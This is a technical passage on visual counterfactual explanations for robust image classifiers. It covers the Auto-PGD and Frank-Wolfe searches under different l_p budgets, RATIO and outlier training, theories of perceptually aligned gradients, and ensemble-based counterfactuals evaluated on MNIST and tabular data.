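A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d=3{,}072$. If the search changes $m$ of these values equally, each can move by $\epsilon/\sqrt m$. On the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, that comes to:

| Budget | Spread over all 1,024 pixels | On 100 pixels | On 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 23 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 47 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 44 | 140 |

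A change of 44 on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, could plausibly darken an ear or add a wheel. But the same budget of 3 allows only three pixels to change from black to white, since each adds $1^2+1^2+1^2=3$ to a sum of squares that cannot exceed 9. High-contrast pictures are therefore difficult. Augustin and colleagues found it very hard to get a meaningful counterfactual for high-contrast house numbers even at a budget of 3, because changing one digit into another means repainting whole strokes.

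A much smaller budget is enough for most images. Recognisable features of the target class appeared at a budget of 1 on both CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. Augustin and colleagues therefore doubt whether adversarial training should use a radius above 1, because that would train the classifier to ignore changes that can make an image look like another class.

### Climbing inside the ball

During training, RATIO's search for worst-case points took steps of a fixed length. For counterfactuals, Augustin and colleagues use 500 steps of Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step length. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD. Each step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the confidence and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

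Let $S$ be the set of images that satisfy both the budget and the pixel limits, and $\Pi_S$ the return to that set. With steps measured by their Euclidean length, one step is

$$z_{k+1}=\Pi_S\!\left(x_k+\eta\,\frac{\nabla\log q_t(x_k)}{\lVert\nabla\log q_t(x_k)\rVert_2}\right)$$

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_S\bigl(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\bigr)$$

The first line is the uphill step used in training, but with an adjustable length $\eta$. (Taking the logarithm changes neither the best image nor the direction of the gradient.) If this step leaves the ball, the projection shortens the total change from the original image to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The second line adds momentum, which stops the search from zigzagging while the steps are long.

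The step length $\eta$ starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. The first step from the original image therefore overshoots and lands on the edge of the ball, except where the pixel limits hold it back. Auto-PGD starts with long steps to explore distant parts of the ball, then shortens them to refine a good candidate. In a run of 500 steps, it checks its progress after steps 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495. It halves $\eta$ if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the confidence, or if the last check left $\eta$ unchanged and the best confidence has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. With $\epsilon = 3$, the step length starts at 6, and eight halvings would bring it down to about 0.02.

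Croce and Hein compared this with fixed steps on robust classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried seven fixed step lengths for 1,000 steps each, and these searches tended to level off at a lower objective than Auto-PGD reached. Giving Auto-PGD more steps made the objective rise more slowly at first but end higher, because the exploration phase lasted longer. The number of steps therefore affects the resulting picture, although it doesn't appear in the formula for $x^{(t)}$.

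### Why the result is only a local optimum

The gradient gives the slope only at the current image. A network's confidence can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and reaching one of them doesn't show whether another is higher. Augustin and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

If the search finds a picture that the classifier gives 95% confidence, that result holds whatever else the ball contains, but if the best it finds is 30%, a better picture may still exist. Even a successful search may have found only one of several quite different ways to reach the target class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues run 75 steps from each of five random starts and keep the picture with the highest confidence. Showing all five pictures would give some idea of how much the explanation depends on the starting point.

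The search can also stall because the confidence is already as high as it can go. Croce and Hein note that the gradient of the log confidence shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 1, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Boreiko and colleagues found that a non-robust CIFAR-10 classifier reached full confidence after rather small changes, well inside the ball. A robust classifier usually needs more of the budget, so the changes are large enough to see.

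### Strengthening the class already predicted

The formula allows $t$ to be the class that the classifier already predicts. Augustin and colleagues deliberately include this case. For the misclassified dog, they show a second row of pictures in which the search raises the confidence in the wrong class. The features that become clearer in that row are the ones the classifier associates with the wrong class.

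Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, searched for counterfactuals to photographs of the back of the eye, where the disease appears as bleeding and fatty deposits. Their classifier averages the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Starting from an image that the classifier already called diseased with 97% confidence, searching for higher confidence added only three points, but some of the resulting images had new lesions. Searching in the other direction smoothed away the existing lesions. It did not change an unrelated artefact near the optic nerve, which suggests that the classifier does not use that artefact to detect disease.

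In the counterfactuals towards "healthy", the search often covered lesions with blood vessels, and it painted over larger areas as the budget grew. A doctor would see that a real eye does not heal this way, but the pictures still show that the classifier treats the covered areas as signs of disease.

### How the choice of distance shapes the picture

Euclidean distance causes problems on larger photographs. Augustin and colleagues found that the new features often looked overlaid on the original picture, and that several dog heads sometimes appeared instead of one. They attributed these problems to the distance favouring many small changes over a few large ones, and suggested using a more localised distance.

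The Euclidean distance belongs to a family of distances with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^d|\delta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image. The Euclidean case is $p=2$, or $l_2$ for short, and $l_1$ simply adds up the absolute changes. To see what $p$ does, suppose that the log-confidence rises at a constant rate $w_i$ as value $i$ goes up, and ignore the pixel limits. The best change then maximises $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ for a given $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$. With a multiplier $\mu$ for the budget, setting the derivative to zero gives $|w_i|=p\mu\,|\delta_i|^{p-1}$, so for $p>1$

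$$|\delta_i|=\left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

With $p=2$, a value with ten times the gradient of another changes ten times as much. With $p=1.5$, the exponent is 2, so it changes a hundred times as much. As $p$ approaches 1, the change becomes concentrated in the value with the largest gradient.

This explains the changes in the background. An object might cover 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, with a gradient of 1 for each of its colour values and 0.1 for each value elsewhere. The background would then get 48% of the total change under $l_2$, because it has so many more pixels, but 8% under $l_{1.5}$ and none under $l_1$.

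Concentrating the change too much causes a different problem. Croce and Hein (2021) studied the $l_1$ search in *Mind the Box*. Its best step would change a single value if pixel values had no limits. Because they must stay between 0 and 1, the step changes one value until it reaches a limit, then moves to the next until the budget runs out. For a random image, this changes roughly $2\epsilon$ values, or about 24 of the 3,072 at their CIFAR-10 budget of 12. Changing so few values per step would make the search slow, so their $l_1$ version of Auto-PGD starts by changing a fifth of all values at once and changes fewer later. When Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues generated counterfactuals with $l_1$, single pixels turned extreme, unnatural colours, so they settled on $p=1.5$ as a compromise.

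### One Frank-Wolfe step

Auto-PGD has to return to the ball after every step. For $l_2$ that means rescaling the change, but for $l_{1.5}$ no efficient formula is available. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues therefore adapted an older optimisation method, Frank-Wolfe, that never leaves the permitted set in the first place. One step consists of

$$s_k=\underset{s\in S}{\arg\max}\ \bigl\langle s,\nabla\log q_t(x_k)\bigr\rangle,\qquad x_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x_k+\gamma_k\,s_k$$

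The first part finds the image $s_k$ in $S$ that would be best if the gradient at $x_k$ held everywhere. The second part moves a fraction $\gamma_k$ of the way towards $s_k$. Since $S$ is convex, every point on the line segment between two of its images is also in $S$.

The formula for $|\delta_i|$ above already gives most of the answer for $s_k$. The pixel limits add one condition, because value $i$ can change only by the room $r_i$ left before it reaches 0 or 1. The change from the original image to $s_k$ therefore has size

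$$|\delta_i|=\min\left\{r_i,\ \left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\right\}$$

and the sign of $w_i$, the gradient at $x_k$. Values that run out of room leave more of the budget for the others, and $\mu$ takes the value at which the total change just fits the budget. Finding it takes little more than sorting the values. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the limits and clipped the image afterwards, which gave slightly lower confidences.

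In a small example, the original image has three values, all 0.5, the budget is 0.35 under $l_{1.5}$, and the current candidate is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) with gradient (4, 2, 1). The changes to the original image are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, and using the whole budget makes them 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02. Adding them to the original gives $s_k$ = (0.82, 0.58, 0.52). With $\gamma_k=0.5$, the next candidate is halfway between the current one and $s_k$, at (0.71, 0.54, 0.51).

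The "Auto" in Auto-Frank-Wolfe refers to how it chooses $\gamma_k$, which is $M/(2+\sqrt k)$. $M$ starts at 2 and drops by a quarter whenever either of Auto-PGD's two conditions for halving its step size holds. (The appendix prints the denominator as $\sqrt{k+2}$, but the first step would then go beyond $s_0$.) With 75 steps, this schedule reached a higher average log-confidence on ImageNet than any fixed schedule Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues tried. With 25 or 125 steps, it came second. On $l_2$ balls, where both solvers work, Auto-PGD reached slightly higher confidences.

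### Comparing the distances

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues compared the three distances on ImageNet, using a classifier trained to be robust under $l_2$ and then briefly retrained to resist other kinds of change. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more similar in the features that a standard image network extracts. They computed the FID separately for 10,000 counterfactuals from test photographs and for counterfactuals from off-distribution images, then averaged the two. Using only the test photographs would favour a method that changes nothing, since they are already realistic.

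They measured how well the changes match the object on 2,048 photographs with outlined objects. In each photograph, they took the pixels that account for 95% of the change and divided the area these pixels share with the object by the total area the two cover. Eighteen machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals also judged examples made from 94 images. For each quality, they could tick any number of the three versions.

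| | $l_1$, budget 400 | $l_{1.5}$, budget 50 | $l_2$, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FID (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Judged realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Judged to add meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Judged subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The case against $l_1$ is clear, but the choice between $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ is much closer. The researchers found $l_{1.5}$ more realistic (p = 0.02) and more subtle (p = 0.00005), with no real difference in meaningfulness. These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats all answers as independent although each person judged many pictures. The ranking by FID also depends on the classifier. The same ImageNet network had a better FID with $l_2$ before the extra retraining (15.6 against 16.4), and a RATIO network on CIFAR-10 also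 had a better FID with $l_2$ (19.1 against 19.5).

The budgets complicate the comparison further, because nothing makes 400, 50 and 12 equivalent. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels they work out as follows:

| Distance and budget | Change per value if spread evenly (of 255) | Pixels it could turn from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| $l_1$, 400 | 0.7 | 133 |
| $l_{1.5}$, 50 | 4.5 | 118 |
| $l_2$, 12 | 7.9 | 48 |

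The $l_2$ budget allows the largest change across the whole picture. In one example, a search that started from a photograph of a Samoyed and targeted "Pomeranian" reached 33% confidence with $l_1$, 94% with $l_{1.5}$ and 99% with $l_2$. With a smaller $l_2$ budget, the change might have looked subtler and still reached 94%, so some of the advantage of $l_{1.5}$ could come from the choice of budgets.

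The retinal study compared $p=1.5$, 2 and 4 and found the opposite. The most spread-out changes ($p=4$) looked the most natural, while those with $p=1.5$ looked like a cartoon. The choice of $p$ barely affected how well the changes matched lesions marked on 41 images (an overlap of 0.13 for $p=1.5$ and 0.12 for the other two). So a distance that suits photographs of animals may not suit other images.

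### Choosing the target, the budget and the region

Some target classes are easier to reach than others with the same budget. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues show a picture of a coral reef that their classifier misclassified as a Gila monster. Under $l_{1.5}$ with budgets of 50, 75 and 100, its confidence in "valley" reached 79%, 94% and 98%, while its confidence in "volcano" reached 91%, 100% and 100%. In their user study, the worst-rated pictures came from attempts to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat, which failed within the budget under all three distances. Most of their examples use targets from the same broad category as the original, such as one fruit for another, because unrelated classes can require repainting the whole image.

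Larger budgets make the new features stronger and usually make the picture less subtle. No single budget suits every image, so Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues recommend letting the user vary it and watch the picture change. This also guards against reading too much into one picture, because a feature that appears at a small budget and keeps growing is better evidence of what the classifier responds to than one that appears only at the largest budget.

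The user can also restrict where the search may change the image. In the retinal study, the search could alter only the disc of the eye, not the black surround. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* argues for such limits in general, because people easily read what they already expect into changes scattered over a whole image. If a search restricted to a bird's beak still reaches the target class, then changing the beak was enough, but the classifier might not have relied on the beak if the search could also have changed the rest of the picture.

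Other methods count the changed pixels directly. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) penalises that count and favours changes near the edges of objects. On 50 flower photographs, its method changed fewer pixels than two older ones. But the $l_1$ results show that changing fewer pixels does not guarantee a realistic picture, and adjusting the distance does not fully solve this problem. In later work, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues write in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that methods based on robust classifiers often still produce unrealistic artefacts.

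## What off-distribution uncertainty adds to the explanation

RATIO changes ordinary training in two ways, so a recognisable counterfactual from a RATIO network doesn't show which change was responsible. Augustin and colleagues ran the same search on networks trained with only some of RATIO's components and compared the resulting images. The table gives the results for ordinary test photographs. "Worst case" means that training searched a ball around each image, and AT-0.5 is adversarial training alone with radius 0.5.

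| Network | Labelled photographs in training | Outliers in training | Counterfactuals show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | none | noise |
| Outlier exposure | unaltered | unaltered | noise |
| ACET | unaltered | worst case | class features |
| AT-0.5 | worst case | none | class features |
| RATIO | worst case | worst case | class features |

Outlier exposure fails here even though it gives a network very low confidence on unfamiliar images. The counterfactual search starts from a photograph, not from one of those images, and moves a short way in the direction that raises confidence fastest. Training on unaltered outliers does little to change that direction.

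The ACET result is more surprising because ACET trains on worst-case changes to outliers but not to labelled photographs, and its counterfactuals still contain features of the target class. ACET also used a smaller network, so this row differs from the others in more than its training. Network size alone probably doesn't explain the features, since small networks with ordinary training have adversarial examples too.

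RATIO and AT-0.5 gave pictures of similar quality. Adding outliers to adversarial training seems to help little when the goal is only a recognisable picture and the starting photograph is of the kind the network trained on. The evidence is weak, though, because the method's inventors compared the pictures by eye, without ratings from outside judges, and most of the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Larger images might show differences that are hidden at this size.

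### Starting from unfamiliar images

RATIO and AT-0.5 differ when the search starts from an image that belongs to none of the classes. A photograph of a dog already has fur, legs and a face, which a search for "cat" can rework. A house number has none of these, so a well-behaved network should have low confidence in every class until the search has added features of one. Augustin and colleagues took off-distribution images and raised each network's confidence in the class to which it already gave the highest probability. Using that class as the target makes the test demanding.

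AT-0.5 and JEM-0, the joint energy model, became highly confident before the images had strong features of the class. RATIO and ACET mostly didn't, though the paper's appendix shows starting images from which RATIO also becomes overconfident.

Worst-case training on either photographs or outliers was enough to produce recognisable counterfactuals of test photographs. In this second experiment, only the two methods that search for the worst case around outliers do well. The comparison omits adversarial training on photographs combined with unaltered outliers. Testing this combination would show whether training a robust classifier also requires the search around each outlier, which takes up most of RATIO's training time.

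### Confidence against distance

Augustin and colleagues also plotted average confidence against the search radius, once around CIFAR-10 test photographs and once around off-distribution images. In the first plot, an attack tries to lower the confidence in the correct class. RATIO's confidence declines gradually, which is the best result. An immediate drop would mean that the network has adversarial examples, and no drop at all would mean that it doesn't respond to changes large enough to turn a dog into a cat.

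The second plot shows the highest confidence the search finds within each radius of an unfamiliar image. With ten classes, confidence should start near 10% and rise slowly. AT-0.5 and JEM-0 become confident at smaller radii than RATIO does. Even an ideal classifier's curve has to rise, because a change of radius 1 is enough to add recognisable features to a CIFAR-10 image. The curve is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the images. An average confidence of 60% at that radius would be a mistake if they still looked like house numbers, but reasonable if they had begun to look like trucks.

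Before comparing confidences, Augustin and colleagues calibrated every network by temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant. RATIO was underconfident even on real photographs, so without this step it would have had an unfair advantage, and its low confidence on a house number would have proved little.

After scaling, 90% confidence means roughly the same thing for every network on ordinary test photographs. Differences between the networks on unfamiliar images are then more likely to come from what they learned about such images.

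### A good picture and a warranted confidence

A counterfactual can look right even when its confidence is unwarranted. Suppose AT-0.5 turns a dog into a convincing cat and gives it 95% confidence. The image may well show what the network associates with cats. But AT-0.5 can also give high confidence to images without any strong features of the class, so its 95% is weak evidence that the search has added features of a cat. The same confidence from RATIO is better evidence of this.

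The classifier can also assign low confidence to a convincing picture. The outliers for CIFAR-100 included many people, so this could happen in a search for "girl" or "woman".

Outlier training seems to matter more for the classifier's confidence than for the counterfactual image. This fits the experiments on small images, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training produces recognisable images.

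### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

Robust classifiers often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that pick out features a person would also consider relevant. A counterfactual search follows such gradients for many steps, so the reason for this alignment should also explain much of what appears in the resulting images.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input, also produces perceptually aligned gradients, as adversarial training does. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust.

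More recent evidence comes from privacy attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct the kind of image it was trained on. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients in these attacks generally have more recognisable structure when the network is more robust. The paper adds that an attack can fail even when its gradients are meaningful, because they describe only the path the attack took. A counterfactual search can also fail despite meaningful gradients, for the same reason.

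One explanation starts from the fact that ordinary training does not fully determine a classifier's gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. A simple way is to add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$ but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, because they depend only on differences between logits. The paper argues that adversarial training prevents such manipulation because the attack makes its loss depend on the gradients.

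This can't be the whole answer for counterfactuals, because adding $g$ to every logit changes neither the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows, nor the gradient of $\log q_t$, which the counterfactual search follows. A weaker version of the argument does apply. Ordinary training fixes the network's outputs at the training images but leaves the slopes around them largely free. Outlier exposure fixes the outputs at more images and still leaves the slopes free, so this version correctly predicts noise.

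### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a fuller explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that real images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Near a photograph, some directions run along the surface to other realistic images, and the rest lead off it. The gradient of an output $f$ is therefore the sum of a part along the surface and a part off it, $\nabla f=g_{\text{on}}+g_{\text{off}}$.

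Now add random noise $u$ with a small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average square of this is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If only the off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$ of the noise remains, the average is $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. So as $\sigma$ goes to zero,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

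The left side is small when the network is robust to off-manifold noise relative to noise in general, and the right side is small when the gradient runs almost entirely along the manifold. By the theorem, these two properties are therefore equivalent for small noise. The theorem doesn't cover a search that travels a long way across a curved manifold.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is less obvious why it should favour off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, so the classification loss limits how far training can reduce $g_{\text{on}}$ but not $g_{\text{off}}$. They acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous proof.

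Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then added noise along the manifold or away from it. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. As robust training became stronger, this sensitivity fell steadily while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

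Srinivas and colleagues also measured, rather than judged by eye, how closely each classifier's gradient matches the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They estimated that direction with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and compared it with the gradient using a similarity measure that agrees well with human perception. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, so too large a training radius could make counterfactuals worse as well as reduce accuracy.

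None of the robust training methods in these experiments used outliers, so any prediction about RATIO is an extension of the theory. The outliers for CIFAR-10 were mostly photographs. Flattening a network's response to fine noise around them could plausibly flatten it around CIFAR-10 photographs too, which would explain ACET's class features. Outlier exposure doesn't flatten this response. The theory concerns slopes near the data, so it doesn't predict how confident a network will be on an image of a house number.

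### What the ideal classifier would do

The formula for the ideal output under outlier training allows a more definite prediction. Take an input whose class is not in doubt and write $r$ for $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x))$, the density of the labelled data relative to the weighted density of the outliers. The ideal confidence $q$ and its gradient are

$$q=\frac{r+1/K}{r+1},\qquad \nabla q=\frac{1-1/K}{(1+r)^2}\,\nabla r$$

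Training with outliers gives the search a gradient to follow even where the class is certain, whereas without them that gradient would be zero. The gradient weakens as the search proceeds. With ten classes, the factor multiplying $\nabla r$ falls from 0.225 at $r=1$ to 0.009 at $r=9$.

This prediction is about an ideal network trained without the search for worst cases, but it fits the two experiments fairly well. Counterfactuals of test photographs start close to the data, so the extra pull changes little, and RATIO and AT-0.5 produce similar images. Training on outliers makes a difference for house numbers, which start far from the data.

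Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier's gradients involve only the parts of an image that carry information about the class, such as the animal and not the grass behind it. Outlier training changes which parts are informative. If CIFAR-10 photographs usually have one object in the middle and the outliers don't, that arrangement becomes a reason for confidence whatever the class. As a side effect, RATIO's counterfactuals could change the composition or background more than AT-0.5's do, though the visual comparison can't establish whether this happens.

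### Newer theories

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks with two classes, trained on an objective closely related to standard adversarial training. They prove that as the data and the network grow and the training radius shrinks at suitable rates, the solutions approach a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on average. Among such classifiers, it minimizes a combination of complexity and average gradient size.

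The theorem's measure of gradient size depends on the attack. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the measure is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours gradients that are zero for most pixels. RATIO's attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change, so the measure is the gradient's Euclidean length, which favours small gradients but not sparse ones in particular.

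Lunk and colleagues also assume that data occur everywhere in the input space, so their theorem has no off-distribution region. Outliers could supply data where the training set has none. An outlier with a randomly drawn label has the same average cross-entropy as one with a uniform target, so outlier training nearly fits the theorem. Under the theorem, training would then favour small gradients around the outliers too, as in ACET and RATIO.

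*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a concept. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. In more robust networks, these sets have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. This account gives the most direct prediction about outliers, which is that training on them should help to the extent that it removes meaningless images from these sets. Training on worst-case outliers should therefore help more than training on unaltered ones, but it still leaves most of the space untouched, which could be why RATIO has failures of its own.

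A last group of explanations treats a classifier's logits as a model of the images themselves. In Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, this model takes the form of an energy,

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

which should be low for typical images and high for others. They build on earlier theoretical work suggesting that robust classifiers learn such a function implicitly. RATIO's outlier term doesn't control it. If all ten logits are 0, the energy is −2.3, and if all ten are 5, it is −7.3, but the confidence is 10% in both cases. A RATIO network can therefore be properly unsure about a house number and still give it the energy of a typical photograph. Yin and colleagues start their own training search from the same kind of outliers, but raise the energy of the images it finds instead of making the class probabilities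 equal.

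## Counterfactuals from ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

RATIO trains a classifier to be uncertain on outlier images, so the classifier's confidence depends on which images the researchers collected. Schut and colleagues instead train several networks on the same labelled data, without outliers, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

Low disagreement among an ensemble of networks, or low epistemic uncertainty, serves as a stand-in for $p(x')$, the factor in Bayes' rule that softmax confidence leaves out. The networks differ mainly because each starts training from different random weights. Since they fit the same data, they have to agree near the training points but can differ elsewhere, so strong disagreement at $x'$ suggests that $x'$ is far from the data. Schut and colleagues cite experiments by Gal and Smith in which the epistemic uncertainty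 of such ensembles was lower where data were more likely.

Disagreement between ensemble members is only an indirect sign that an input is rare, and it depends on the kinds of function the members can be. In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A had a training point at −1 and class B had one at +1. Suppose two linear classifiers have the same slope as before and boundaries at −0.2 and 0.2. At $x=0$, their confidences in B are 0.60 and 0.40. At $x=5$, far beyond the data, they are 0.99997 and 0.99993, so the classifiers hardly disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates the same effect in two dimensions. The prediction at a point far from the data is fairly certain if the candidate boundaries are straight lines and uncertain if they may be curved.

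Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, but the theorem by Hein and colleagues still applies to each ReLU network in an ensemble. Far from the data, each network gives some class a probability near 1, so the ensemble can be uncertain only if its members predict different classes, and ordinary training does not make them do so.

### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble with $M$ members outputs the average $\bar p=\frac1M\sum_m p_m$ of their class probabilities. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how uncertain a list of probabilities is. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. As with the variance earlier, the total splits into two parts:

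$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For two members and two classes, with natural logarithms (so the unit is the nat), this gives:

| Members' confidence in the target class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
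| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

As in the earlier variance example, the first two rows have the same averaged confidence and total uncertainty, but in the second row most of that uncertainty comes from disagreement.

Schut and colleagues want counterfactuals to have low epistemic uncertainty, which should make them realistic, and low aleatoric uncertainty, which should make them unambiguous, so they use the total uncertainty without computing the two parts separately. A high enough confidence threshold rules out most disagreement between ensemble members anyway. If 50 members have an average confidence of 99% in the target class, none of them can give it less than 50%.

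### From low entropy to high confidence

Schut and colleagues start from the objective $\lambda\,\ell(x',y')+h(x')$, where $\ell=-\log p(y'\mid x')$ is the cross-entropy for the target class and $h$ is the total entropy. They then drop $h$, because their Proposition 1 states that an input that minimises the cross-entropy also minimises the entropy. The proof is that cross-entropy reaches its lower bound of 0 only when the target class has probability 1. Every other class then has probability 0, so the entropy is also 0, which is its minimum.

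The proposition concerns this ideal minimum, which a softmax output never quite reaches. Away from this minimum, the two terms can be lowest at different inputs. Suppose there are three classes, with the target class listed first, and the search can reach only two candidates, with probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.55, 0). The first has the lower cross-entropy, but its entropy is 1.04, compared with 0.69 for the second. At 99% confidence this disagreement hardly matters, since only 1% is left to divide among the other classes.

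A more serious limitation is that the proposition is only about the classifier's outputs. It also holds for an ordinary network that classifies an image of a dog with invisible noise added as a cat with 99.99% confidence. The entropy is almost zero, but the image still shows a dog. Low entropy indicates that a counterfactual is plausible only if the classifier is uncertain about implausible inputs, which depends on how it was trained.

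The actual search discourages disagreement more than the proposition suggests, because it follows the gradient of the members' average loss rather than the loss of their average output. Two members that give the target class confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 have an average loss of 2.31, while two that both give it 0.5 have an average loss of 0.69, although the average confidence is 0.5 in both cases.

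### Changing one pixel at a time

The search adapts an adversarial attack called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes one input feature at a time. In each round, it computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to every feature and picks the feature with the steepest slope, skipping any that it has already changed $n$ times. It moves that feature by a fixed amount $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the permitted range. The search ends when the averaged confidence in the target class reaches a threshold $\gamma$, or after $N$ rounds. (The published pseudocode adds the sign of the loss gradient, which would raise the loss. The step needs the opposite sign.)

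For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Schut and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.2$ and $n=5$, so five changes can turn a black pixel white. The limit of 3,920 rounds is enough to change every pixel five times.

The search has no budget and no distance term. The counterfactual stays near the original only because the search changes few features and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. A user can lock features, such as the location of a house in a model that predicts whether it will sell for \$300,000. If the search doesn't reach the threshold, it can report failure instead of returning a counterfactual the ensemble is unsure about.

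### Results on digits and tables

On MNIST, the ensemble consisted of 50 small networks with a combined accuracy of 98.5%. Schut and colleagues also trained it adversarially. They followed each ordinary training step with a step on a batch that included images altered by a one-step attack. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.15, which was enough to fool an ordinarily trained classifier 90% of the time. So their main results used adversarial training but no outliers.

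They compared their method with JSMA and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which uses an autoencoder to pull the counterfactual towards a prototype, the average of encoded members of the target class. They measured realism with IM1, which divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class by that of one trained only on the original class. A lower IM1 indicates a more realistic counterfactual, although the metric has flaws. They measured the size of the change as the sum of the absolute changes in all features. Each figure is an average over 100 test inputs and ten random seeds.

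| Data | Method | IM1 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| | Prototype | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| | Prototype | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| | Prototype | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |

The ensemble method had the best IM1 score on all three datasets. On the two tabular datasets, it changed the inputs about twice as much as either other method, so at least some of the extra realism came from making larger changes. On MNIST, a score of 0.98 means that the autoencoders for the original and target classes reconstructed the average counterfactual about equally well, so by this measure it resembled the original class almost as much as the target class.

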